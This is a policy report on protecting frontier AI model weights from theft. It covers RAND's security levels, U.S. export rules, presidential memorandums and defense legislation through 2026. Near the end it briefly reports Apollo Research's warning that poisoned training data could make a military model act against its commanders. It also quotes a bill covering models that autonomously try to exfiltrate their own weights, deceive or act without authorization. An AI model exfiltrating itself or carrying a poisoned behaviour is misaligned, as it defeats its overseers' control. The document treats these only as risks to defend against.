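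This level slows developers the most. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault, so an outage could last longer. The developer keeps no backup method for recovering its encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. A developer that loses its keys may therefore lose access to its own model.

In 2024 nobody could build a complete SL5 system. The main obstacle was commercial, because a model on an isolated network can't serve customers online. RAND proposed new hardware modeled on the devices that banks and others use to protect encryption keys. These devices use a key on request without revealing it. A version for AI would hold the weights, accept a question and send out only the answer. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later extended the idea to whole buildings with one-way data links, though this would limit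 connectivity and require fixed software.

RAND estimated that developing and installing the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years, or until 2029 if work had begun immediately. It doubted that companies would start without prompting. A company can pay for guards and isolated networks, but it would probably also need help from the national security community, because intelligence agencies know of attacks that have never become public and governments have long experience protecting top-secret material and the people who handle it.

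### What one gap does

Suppose a developer has implemented almost all of the SL3 measures. It keeps its weights on dedicated machines, lets a dozen employees reach them through a restricted interface, and requires two people to approve any unusual request. But a research team once copied the model to another group of machines for an experiment, and nobody deleted the copy. Those machines have only the basic protections of SL1.

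RAND rates attacks through less secure copies of sensitive data at 2 for OC1 and OC2, 3 for OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5. On those estimates, an amateur has a 20 to 40 percent chance of making progress through the forgotten copy, a crime syndicate or insider 40 to 60 percent, and a state more than 80 percent. The exact odds would depend on how easily an attacker could find the machines. The developer has paid for SL3, but its weights are about as safe as at SL1 because an attacker who uses the forgotten copy never encounters the restricted interface or the two approvals.

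A different gap would let in fewer attackers. If the developer had deleted the copy but never set up an insider threat program, bribery would be the more likely danger. Amateurs and lone professionals score only 1 on bribery, while OC3 and OC4 attackers have a 60 to 80 percent chance of success and OC5 attackers more than 80 percent. The developer would still keep out the attackers SL2 is meant to stop, but it couldn't claim SL3.

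The share of the list that a company has completed is therefore a poor measure of its security. More generally, Nevo and colleagues write that extra spending on defending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defenses against another. They advise developers to finish one level properly before spending on the next, except on measures that take years to implement.

### What developers should do first

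RAND did not tell every developer to aim for SL5. It listed eight urgent steps, most of which it thought a company could complete within about a year if it made them a priority:

- write a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights
- gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- make the interfaces to the model resistant to copying
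- set up insider threat programs
- build several layers of defense
- hire outside testers who can imitate the relevant attackers
- adopt confidential computing, which RAND expected to be harder than the rest

Frontier developers had not fully implemented these steps in 2024. Most of the steps belong to SL2 or SL3, so RAND was in effect reporting that the leading companies still had work to do to protect their models from criminals and their own employees. The list is therefore useful even to readers who doubt that a foreign state will soon steal a model.

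### Criticisms and replies

The benchmarks are lists of recommended measures, and nobody had shown that a company following them would stop the intended attackers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs, calls them preliminary. RAND says they are neither a standard nor a way to certify compliance, and it expected to correct them. It also accepts that a fixed list can distract a company from its own weaknesses. It still chose specific lists because companies that set their own requirements can differ widely on what counts as adequate security. That may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm everyone else. More detailed controls for SL3 and a proposed standard for SL5 did not appear until 2026.

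The feasibility scores are expert judgments, and those for the most advanced attacks rest partly on cases that the experts could not make public. RAND defends the scores by saying that it gave every expert the same definition of success and supported its list with hundreds of real cases. It also argues that any errors are more likely to understate attackers' abilities. Several national security interviewees told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of. That is a good reason not to rely on published incidents alone, but it does not make the individual scores accurate. A company should therefore hesitate to base a large investment on the difference between a 3 and a 4.

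Experts disagreed most seriously about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, including the strongest states, in which case developers could avoid most of the lost productivity of SL4 and SL5. Others said that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation, which would mean that a developer could spend years on SL5 and still lose its weights.

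Past breaches give the pessimists some support. RAND lists organizations that were severely breached despite investing heavily in security, including several American intelligence agencies, which already protect top-secret material. RAND is also more cautious about SL5 than about the lowest level. It says a system at SL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, but says only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The pessimists' argument doesn't make SL4 pointless, however, because a state can run only a handful of OC5 operations. If a developer can stop everything weaker, the state has to choose between that developer's weights and other valuable targets.

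Nevo and colleagues leave developers and governments to decide which level each model needs. They say the choice depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether an attacker could get something comparable elsewhere.

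## 2024 to 2026: from export controls on weights to high-security data centers

RAND's levels gave officials a way to describe how well a developer protects its weights, but no American law or order required developers to reach any of them. Over the next two years, Presidents Biden and Trump tried different ways to keep foreign states from getting American AI. Biden directed the intelligence agencies to address foreign theft of AI, then restricted the export of weights. Trump dropped the export restrictions before companies had to comply. His administration turned instead to secure data centers for government use and offered help to companies that wanted it.

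### Memorandum 25

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the document on AI and national security that his 2023 executive order had called for. In a section on foreign spying, he told agencies that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain the results of American AI work and use them for their own national security purposes (*National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024, in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents). He listed four methods that competitors had used: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage.

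Biden adopted Nakasone and Fick's 2023 argument about a lost lead and made it policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services so that the United States would keep its lead. The policy's section on spying names no country.

The memorandum covers "critical technical artifacts," which Biden defined as information that would make it substantially cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. Under current methods, these include a trained model's weights and, in some cases, its training data and code. Because the definition depends on how much a thief would save, it would still work if the value of a future kind of AI lay outside its weights.

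Biden gave three orders about foreign theft:

- By January 22, 2025, the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, had to review the country's intelligence priorities. They had to recommend changes that would help the agencies identify threats to AI developers and chipmakers.
- By April 22, 2025, the same intelligence office had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to keep reducing those risks.
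- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign party access to critical technical artifacts, training techniques or similar secrets.

The third order addressed pressure from investors, which RAND lists as one route to obtaining model weights. A government committee is better placed to block that route than a developer's engineers are.

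None of the three orders required a developer to protect anything. Biden promised companies government assistance "as necessary" but didn't specify what it would be or who would provide it. He also told the Energy Department to prepare the legal and technical means to move companies' models quickly and securely into government facilities, where the department would test whether the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Such tests could put a developer's weights in a building the developer did not control. The British government had raised a similar problem in 2023 when it considered giving copies to outside testers.

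The memorandum also contains a conflict that security measures cannot resolve. Biden counted insiders among the ways foreign states collect American know-how, but he also made bringing skilled foreigners into American AI work a national security priority, because much of the industry depends on immigrants. He asked for "appropriate vetting" of those who came.

The first of the two deadlines fell two days after Trump took office, so most of the work passed to an administration that had not ordered it. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day but left Memorandum 25 in force for another 16 months.

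### A license to export weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the rule concerns chips, but it also contained the first American export controls on AI models, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS's own summary, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, describes the new control as covering the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight dual-use" models.

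Sending a file to another country can count as an export. BIS created a new category for weights and required a license to send them anywhere in the world or to transfer them between parties within a foreign country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the United States and 18 other places whose companies would get easier treatment, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. If the recipient had its headquarters anywhere else, BIS would apply a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse the license.

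Companies from the listed places could receive weights under an exception, without applying for a license each time. They had to keep the weights out of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and store them in a building that met BIS's security conditions. An American developer could therefore have put a copy of its model in a Brazilian data center run by a Japanese cloud company, but normally not in one run by a Brazilian company.

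BIS also claimed authority over the weights of sufficiently large models trained abroad in data centers built with controlled American chips. The rule covered fine-tuned versions of these models too, and versions compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits.

The rule told cloud companies to be suspicious when a customer from outside the listed places wanted to train a model large enough to fall under the control, and to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. BIS reasoned that weights are so easy to transfer that helping to train such a model created a substantial risk of an illegal export.

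### A threshold that moved with open models

The control did not apply to models with published weights, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. For closed models, BIS used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same as in Executive Order 14110, and added a test that could raise it. A closed model was exempt if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the best model with published weights. BIS would judge capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that it was exempt.

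If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it exceeded the original threshold, while one trained with 5 × 10^26 would still need a license. This is reasonable, because requiring a license for one model protects little if anyone can download another that does the same things.

BIS compared models by the amount of computing used to train them rather than by their capabilities. A developer with a better training method might use 2 × 10^26 operations to produce a model that beat every open one, and its weights would be exempt, while a mediocre model trained inefficiently with 5 × 10^26 operations might need an export license. The test also gave anyone who published a strong model, including a Chinese company, some influence over American controls. By 2026, when Moonshot could publish weights that rivaled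 some advanced closed models, the control would probably have covered only a small group of top models.

### Security conditions for buildings abroad

The storage conditions came closer to a security standard for weights than anything either government had issued in 2023. BIS gave approved data center operators until January 15, 2026, to certify that they met the conditions. The baseline was FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal program for approving cloud services that handle unclassified data, plus nine more controls from NIST's general security catalog. Operators had to put advanced weights, and the secret techniques used to train them, in the highest category for confidentiality, integrity and availability. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year, and BIS could see the result.

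Some conditions required that server rooms have no windows and that the operator have either 24-hour guard patrols or a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also had to install software and hardware to detect tampering, and have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

Companies could apply to become "validated end users," which let them import large numbers of chips for particular data centers without a separate license for each shipment. BIS demanded more of them:

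- no ties, including research agreements, to the military and intelligence bodies that American export law restricts
- no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China or another embargoed country
- a review of owners and senior managers for foreign control and for counterintelligence concerns
- no training of controlled models outside the listed places without permission

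They could still fine-tune a controlled model anywhere BIS allowed them to operate, if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training. They could also let customers query a model or rent chips to run one. BIS was trying to let foreigners use American models without holding the weights.

The BIS baseline is closer to SL3 on RAND's scale than to the higher levels, since FedRAMP High and SL3's general security requirements are both meant for unclassified information. A company that met the baseline would have been much harder for criminals to attack, but it would have had less reason to expect to keep out a leading intelligence service.

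### What an export rule could do about theft

Because spies do not apply for export licenses, the control affected theft only indirectly, by reducing the number of places abroad where a developer could keep its weights and by setting security conditions for those that remained. It set no such conditions for weights kept in American data centers, where the most important copies were, because a developer that stored weights there exported nothing.

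BIS also did not use the rule against insiders. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. BIS waived the new license requirement for permanent, regular employees of companies headquartered in the listed places, so a foreign engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could work with the weights as before. A stricter rule would have deprived developers of many of the people Biden had just said the country needed, but the waiver left screening and monitoring to the companies.

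Export controls on chips restricted the hardware a thief needs to run stolen weights. They could limit how widely a state used a stolen model, but they could not stop everyone from running one. BIS measured chips by their total processing performance, roughly the number of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A single buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million units of this measure a year without an individual license, or around 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 H100s, so one such buyer could hold about 130 copies of a model of that size, far too few for a national economy but more than enough for a single attack.

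### The withdrawal

The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, but companies had until May 15, 2025, also the deadline for public comments, to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Many American technology companies had warned BIS that the rule would disrupt and harm their businesses, but ArentFox Schiff notes that the bureau went ahead with it.

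The Trump administration sided with the critics. In May, before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It also promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. Developers never had to seek a license for their weights under the rule, and the storage conditions due in January 2026 also lost their force. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether such a control would have made weights safer.

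Biden had signed another order in January 2025, the *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (text held by AGORA), on building AI data centers in the United States. He put protecting national security first among its aims. Security policy was already shifting from model weights themselves to the data centers that house them, and Trump's administration took this further.

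### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. Several concern the security of different systems. This table lists the relevant ones as they appear in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Recommendation | Who leads or takes part | Whose systems |
|---|---|---|
| Write new technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, with industry and federally funded research centers | Military and intelligence |
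| Get agencies to use more classified computing | No agency named | Government |
| Work with leading developers so that they can protect their AI from hackers, insiders and other risks | Defense Department, Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | Private developers |
| Keep foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of AI infrastructure | No agency named | Data centers, power and telecommunications in the United States |
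| Set up a center for sharing information about threats to AI security | Department of Homeland Security, with CAISI and the national cyber director's office | Critical infrastructure |

The administration's plan sets its highest standard for data centers that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies, which must withstand attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors." This corresponds to SL5 on RAND's scale, although the plan does not use that scale. The plan also recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and industry work together on a standard, which is some of the work that RAND thought companies could not do alone.

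But the administration wanted these data centers to be secure mainly to protect the data they would hold. It expected agencies to use AI on some of the government's most sensitive information, including raw intelligence. A data center that keeps such information from a foreign state should also protect the model weights stored there, but not weights stored elsewhere.

The administration asked much less of the companies. It recommended that agencies "collaborate" with leading developers to "enable" them to protect their innovations. The recommendation set no security level or deadline, and it did not mention weights, though these are plainly among the things hackers and insiders could steal. It did identify insiders as a danger, and it assigned the work to agencies with some knowledge of espionage.

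As RAND's method makes clear, this division leaves the weights open to theft from the developer. If an intelligence agency runs a frontier model in a building that meets the new standard, while the developer keeps the same weights in a commercial data center at SL3, a foreign state that wants the model can attack the data center rather than the agency's building. The government has protected its own data and secured its copy of the model against tampering, but the model is as easy to steal as before.

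The standards could still help the companies eventually, because developers can adopt published standards voluntarily and agencies can write them into contracts. Suppliers that build hardware for government data centers may also sell it to other customers. The security documents of 2026, including NIST's Special Publication 800-239, gave developers more detailed guidance than the plan did.

The administration also recommended that the intelligence agencies, CAISI and others collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This might reveal that a foreign developer was using a stolen model, which the victim may be unable to discover itself. In the same plan, the administration encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models but left the choice to each developer.

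### NSPM-11

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (DeCesare, 2026) reports that the order set up a framework for assessing frontier models and called for agencies to work more closely with developers. On June 5, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies.

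Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about getting AI into use faster, but it also replaced Memorandum 25, the main presidential order on foreign theft of AI. In the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the Trump administration called the old memorandum outdated and complained that Biden had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. Both complaints are about how the government buys and uses AI, not about the old memorandum's section on foreign spying.

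Several of the new tasks affect the security of models. The dates follow from the deadlines of 90 and 120 days.

| Task | Officials in charge | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A roadmap for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing | The president's science adviser and the budget director, with the Department of War (formerly Defense), the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA | September 3 |
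| A classified annex on sensitive national security issues | Not named | September 3 |
| Partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI | War, Energy, national intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center | October 3 |
| A joint strategy with baseline AI security practices for national security agencies | National intelligence, War and the NSA, with Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury | October 3 |
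| Shared exchanges of AI models and data across separate secure networks | National intelligence, War, Energy and the NSA | October 3 |

The roadmap continues the Action Plan's work on government facilities. Trump wanted it to include new AI computing centers with "appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI in national security work, if Congress funded them. The word "appropriate" is as vague as the language of 2023, whereas the Action Plan had at least specified the attacker that such a building must withstand.

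### Help for willing companies

The partnerships apply directly to the companies that hold the weights. Trump listed six things they might include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint red-team exercises
- help with vetting personnel
- joint research and development on security that companies "cannot undertake alone"
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

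The list closely matches the gaps that RAND found in what companies can do for themselves. An employer trying to catch an applicant planted by a foreign state, for example, can check references and criminal records but cannot see what the FBI or the CIA knows about the applicant's contacts. A red team from the NSA would know of attacks that commercial testers have never seen. Intelligence agencies could also tell a company which of its suppliers or employees a foreign service was approaching, though they may hesitate to reveal how they know.

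Trump ordered officials to develop partnerships but did not order companies to accept them, and officials may leave out any item on the list. One advantage of a voluntary arrangement is that companies are more likely to admit a weakness to a partner than to a regulator who could fine them for it. Personnel vetting in particular needs their cooperation.

The drawback is that the company with the worst security may also be the least willing, perhaps because it does not want the government in its systems or the delays stricter controls cause. If a state steals a dangerous model from that company, good protection at its competitors will not help.

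Trump did not use the word "weights" in NSPM-11. He asked officials to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies," and the only threat he named in that passage was malicious distillation. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* traces this concern to April 2026, when the White House described Chinese laboratories sending millions of queries to American models to copy their capabilities. His definition of AI security covers models, chips, data and applications, so the partnerships can include work on protecting weights. They can also focus mostly on distillation, which requires controls on how customers use a model rather than on who can access its weights.

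Anthropic was then preparing a general release of Mythos-class models, which gave officials a reason to care about protecting the weights themselves. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of testing, and Anthropic had at first shared it only with a small group of trusted partners. A state that stole the weights could use the model to look for vulnerabilities in American systems without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

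Replacing Biden's memorandum with Trump's had mixed results for weight security. The partnerships in Trump's memorandum are more concrete than the assistance Biden promised, and they are to run through the NSA's AI Security Center. But Trump did not renew Biden's instruction to the foreign investment committee or the list of weak points in the AI supply chain. Biden had also asked the agencies to look for foreign threats to American developers, while Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize studying foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, though the same analysts might do both.

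### The government's own copies

By 2026, government facilities mattered more to developers because they were starting to host the developers' models. In May, according to the White House, the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their capabilities on its classified networks. A model can run on a network cut off from the developer's servers only if a copy of its weights is there, so a developer that supplies such a network has to trust the government to protect that copy.

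In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which soldiers depend without the government's knowledge and approval. He also ordered exchanges to let agencies share models across several secure networks. Both measures serve the military's needs, but they give developers less control over copies of their models and put those copies in more places. RAND had advised developers instead to keep their weights on a limited number of monitored systems. The risk depends on how well the receiving networks are protected, and classified networks should be better protected than most companies' networks.

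A week later, on June 12, Trump assigned responsibility for that protection. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) covers national security systems, the computers the government uses for military, intelligence and classified work. It replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. Trump reestablished a committee to set security requirements for these systems, and agencies must follow its directives. NIST's standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. Each agency must keep an inventory of its systems, and the NSA must propose thresholds for reporting incidents.

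The NSA's director can also issue an emergency directive when he learns of a serious threat, including a threat to a system that a contractor runs for an agency. If a developer operates a model for the Pentagon on such a system, the Pentagon may have to impose protective measures at short notice. The memorandum does not cover the data center where the same developer trains its next model unless that data center is also a national security system.

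Trump linked the two memorandums by requiring the committee to coordinate one of its reports with the NSPM-11 computing roadmap. The report, due by September 10, had to cover cloud services for civilian agencies at the Secret and Top Secret levels and include recommended secure settings. An agency that wants to run a frontier model on classified data will need both the computing and the settings.

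Officials can give government agencies orders about security and ask for proof that they have followed them, but can only offer the companies help. A foreign intelligence service would therefore probably prefer to target the companies.

### Reactions to the memorandum

Press coverage emphasized protecting models. Government Executive, which many federal employees read, reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) that agencies now had to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. That describes the aim well, but agencies can only offer partnerships to protect privately held models.

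Advocacy groups were divided, mostly over how the government would use AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum. In Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the group pointed to the updated policy on autonomous weapons, the plans for secure computing and the hiring of technical experts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which defends civil liberties, criticized it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. This objection concerns surveillance and military use, and is compatible with support for securing model weights.

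*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expected agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. It also warned clients that agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy. Agencies could also use contracts to demand better protection of weights, at least from developers that want government business. However, Trump's stated worry about contractors was that they might withhold or alter the AI that the military relies on. A requirement for every frontier developer, whether or not it sold to the government, would need a firmer legal basis than a memorandum to agencies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts discussed what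 Congress should do next.

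## 2025 and 2026: Congress and the states legislate on AI theft

Congress began work on AI theft a year before Trump signed NSPM-11. It acted mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened this way. A proposal that might never get its own vote can become law as part of a much larger bill, but negotiators may cut it down first, as they did with a plan to have the NSA work out how to protect advanced AI from foreign spies.

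### The House playbook

On June 11, 2025, Representative Darin LaHood, joined by another Republican and two Democrats, introduced H.R. 3919, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for defending advanced AI against theft by states and other well-resourced attackers.

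The playbook would have covered AI that the NSA director judged would gravely threaten national security if stolen. LaHood's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, persuasion and self-improvement. His definition of theft included copying weights, architectures or core algorithmic insights through hacking, insiders or the "exploitation of public interfaces." The last phrase would probably cover some distillation.

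The bill would have required the NSA to find the weak points of developers and their data centers, especially those that ordinary computer systems don't share, and to identify which components and information would meaningfully help a rival build such AI. It listed two main candidates: the models with their key components, and the core insights behind training, running and engineering them. A developer with a limited security budget needs to know how much each is worth to a thief. If a stolen training method would save a rival more than stolen weights, for example, a cap on outgoing data would protect the weights, the less valuable of the two.

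LaHood also wanted the NSA to identify the levels of security, "if any," that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. For those levels, the agency would have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government environment, covering protection of the weights, security clearances, access controls, counterintelligence and emergency plans.

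RAND had already concluded that companies probably could not reach SL5 without help from the national security community. The bill would have required the NSA to identify when this help would not be enough and the government would have to supervise the work or do it itself. It did not commit anyone to such a project, and it stated that this part of the bill authorized no regulation or enforcement.

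The NSA director would have had to interview experts, visit AI facilities and work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to secure models against nation-states, a description that fits RAND. Congress would have received a first report after 90 days and a final one after 270, with a public version.

### From the Senate bill to section 6601

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced their own version, S. 3202, on November 19, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) replaced the playbook with "security guidance" and added sabotage and the AI supply chain. It was more direct about weights, listing procedures to protect them among the strategies the NSA would have to provide. The House bill's specific reference to protecting weights was part of the hypothetical government project, which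 Young and Kelly left out.

A month later, on December 18, the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 became law with a much shorter version. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (AGORA, 2025) adds a task to an existing law on the NSA's AI Security Center.

| | House bill, H.R. 3919 | Senate bill, S. 3202 | Section 6601, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | AI Security Playbook | Security guidance | Security guidance |
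| Attackers | States and other well-resourced actors | The same, if foreign | States only |
| Threat | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| What would help a rival | Models, their key components and core insights | Parts of the AI supply chain | Parts of the supply chain or of a product's life cycle |
| Weights | Named | Named | Not named |
| Insider threats and vetting | Named, for a government project | Named, for developers | Not named |
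| When government should oversee or build AI | NSA must analyze | Absent | Absent |
| Contact with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Optional |

The wording of section 6601 is closer to that of the Senate bill. Both, for instance, cover ways for an attacker to compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. The NSA can still write about weights and insiders, since its general duty to identify weaknesses and defenses covers both. But it could also comply by publishing a general guide to AI security with little about either, much like the international guidelines of 2023.

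Without the reports, Congress will find it harder to notice if the NSA does little. Under the House bill's schedule, the final report would have been due on September 14, 2026, counting from enactment on December 18, 2025. Section 6601 has no deadline. The NSA must publish the guidance, but it may do so at a classified level and choose who receives it, so the lack of a public document would not show that the agency had done nothing.

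Congress did add one useful provision, found in neither earlier bill, that allows the NSA to provide computing resources when it collaborates with companies, researchers or other agencies on the safety and security of models. Collaboration is voluntary, as it later was under NSPM-11, and no developer has to follow the guidance.

### Security as a condition of Pentagon contracts

Section 1513 of the same law goes further because it can oblige companies to protect weights. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for AI that the department acquires. The secretary must then change the Pentagon's procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to implement the framework.

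Congress explicitly included weights in what the framework covers, along with source code, training data and the methods used to develop a system. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, compromised suppliers and theft. Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do, with priority given to the most capable systems. The strictest requirements for those systems must provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

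The definition might close part of the gap that the administration's Action Plan left around developers' own data centers. Section 1513 covers an acquired system and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. That could include the copy of the weights that the developer keeps for its other customers, or only what the contractor stores or runs for the Pentagon. Congress did not specify which, but it did say that the rules should be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each contractor handles. Either way, the section does not cover models that the Pentagon has not acquired.

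The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for the provision, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the requirements give suppliers a commercial reason to build in protection against model theft. But Kraus points out that the Pentagon's AI strategy of early 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," which he thinks might weaken the safety reviews in the new law. He is more optimistic about cybersecurity, where the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree.

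Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, gave another reason for these controls in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). It warned that an insider or outsider could poison a military model's training data so that the model later acts against its commanders' intentions. Protection against theft alone would not prevent this, because the attacker would be changing the model rather than copying it.

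The secretary had to give the congressional defense committees a status update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Congress did not require him to publish it, so outsiders may not know what it contained or whether he delivered it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated April 7, describes sections 1513 and 6601 as instructions to the agencies and mentions no finished framework or guidance. There is therefore no public basis yet for saying that either section has made a developer's weights harder to steal.

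### A bill to make contractors report theft

On June 2, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 4656, which would make the Pentagon's frontier AI suppliers report thefts and attempted thefts of weights. Much of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) concerns autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its definition of a "covered incident" has seven parts, and the first is about weights:

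- "Theft, unauthorized access, unauthorized acquisition, or exfiltration of model weights"
- This includes "instances in which a model autonomously attempts to exfiltrate such model weights," as well as autonomous attempts to "acquire unauthorized access to systems containing such model weights."
- It also includes "credible evidence indicating attempts or material vulnerabilities" relating to such theft or access.

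A contractor would therefore have to report a serious weakness in its defenses even if nobody had exploited it. The same rule would cover both outside spies and misaligned models that try to take their own weights, so the contractor would have to report a model's attempt without first determining whether a foreign agent was behind it.

The company would have 72 hours from discovery to file an initial report on any of these incidents. The same deadline would apply to foreign attempts to obtain sensitive AI information, including through employees who hide whom they work for, and to compromised suppliers and tampering with training data. Companies would have seven days to report newly discovered flaws that could allow extraction or misuse, and worrying behavior such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action. Both deadlines could apply to a flaw that exposes the weights, because it fits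 both the first part of the definition and the later part on flaws. Gillibrand left it to the Pentagon to issue guidance with examples.

Her proposed reporting duty would cover more models than section 1513 does. A company that supplies one frontier model to the Pentagon would have to report incidents affecting any AI model it develops or hosts, including models it has never sold. The Pentagon would add this duty to new contracts and amend old ones to include it. It would have to pass each report to the NSA's AI Security Center and notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving it. The reports would give the government a record of attempts to steal leading developers' weights, which it currently has to assemble from intelligence work and voluntary company reports. Frontier developers with no Pentagon contract would still not have to report incidents.

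### The defense act for 2027

Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which approved its version of the next NDAA on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's AI provisions as a framework for military use that emphasizes human judgment and responsibility. The Senate NDAA bill is S. 4784, sponsored by Senator Roger Wicker, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

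The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A subcommittee draft from May included a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). According to the committee's summary, the program covers only AI systems within the Defense Department, so it might not cover a theft from a developer's own data center. Contractors covered by Gillibrand's proposal would have to report such a theft.

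In June, Representative Pat Harrigan tried to revive the idea the Senate had dropped from LaHood's bill. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Harrigan (2026) proposed that the Pentagon assess the value of a centralized, highly secure project of its own to develop artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. The assessment would cover the project's size, location, chain of command and defenses against Chinese espionage. LaHood had wanted only a description of such a project, as part of a study of security levels.

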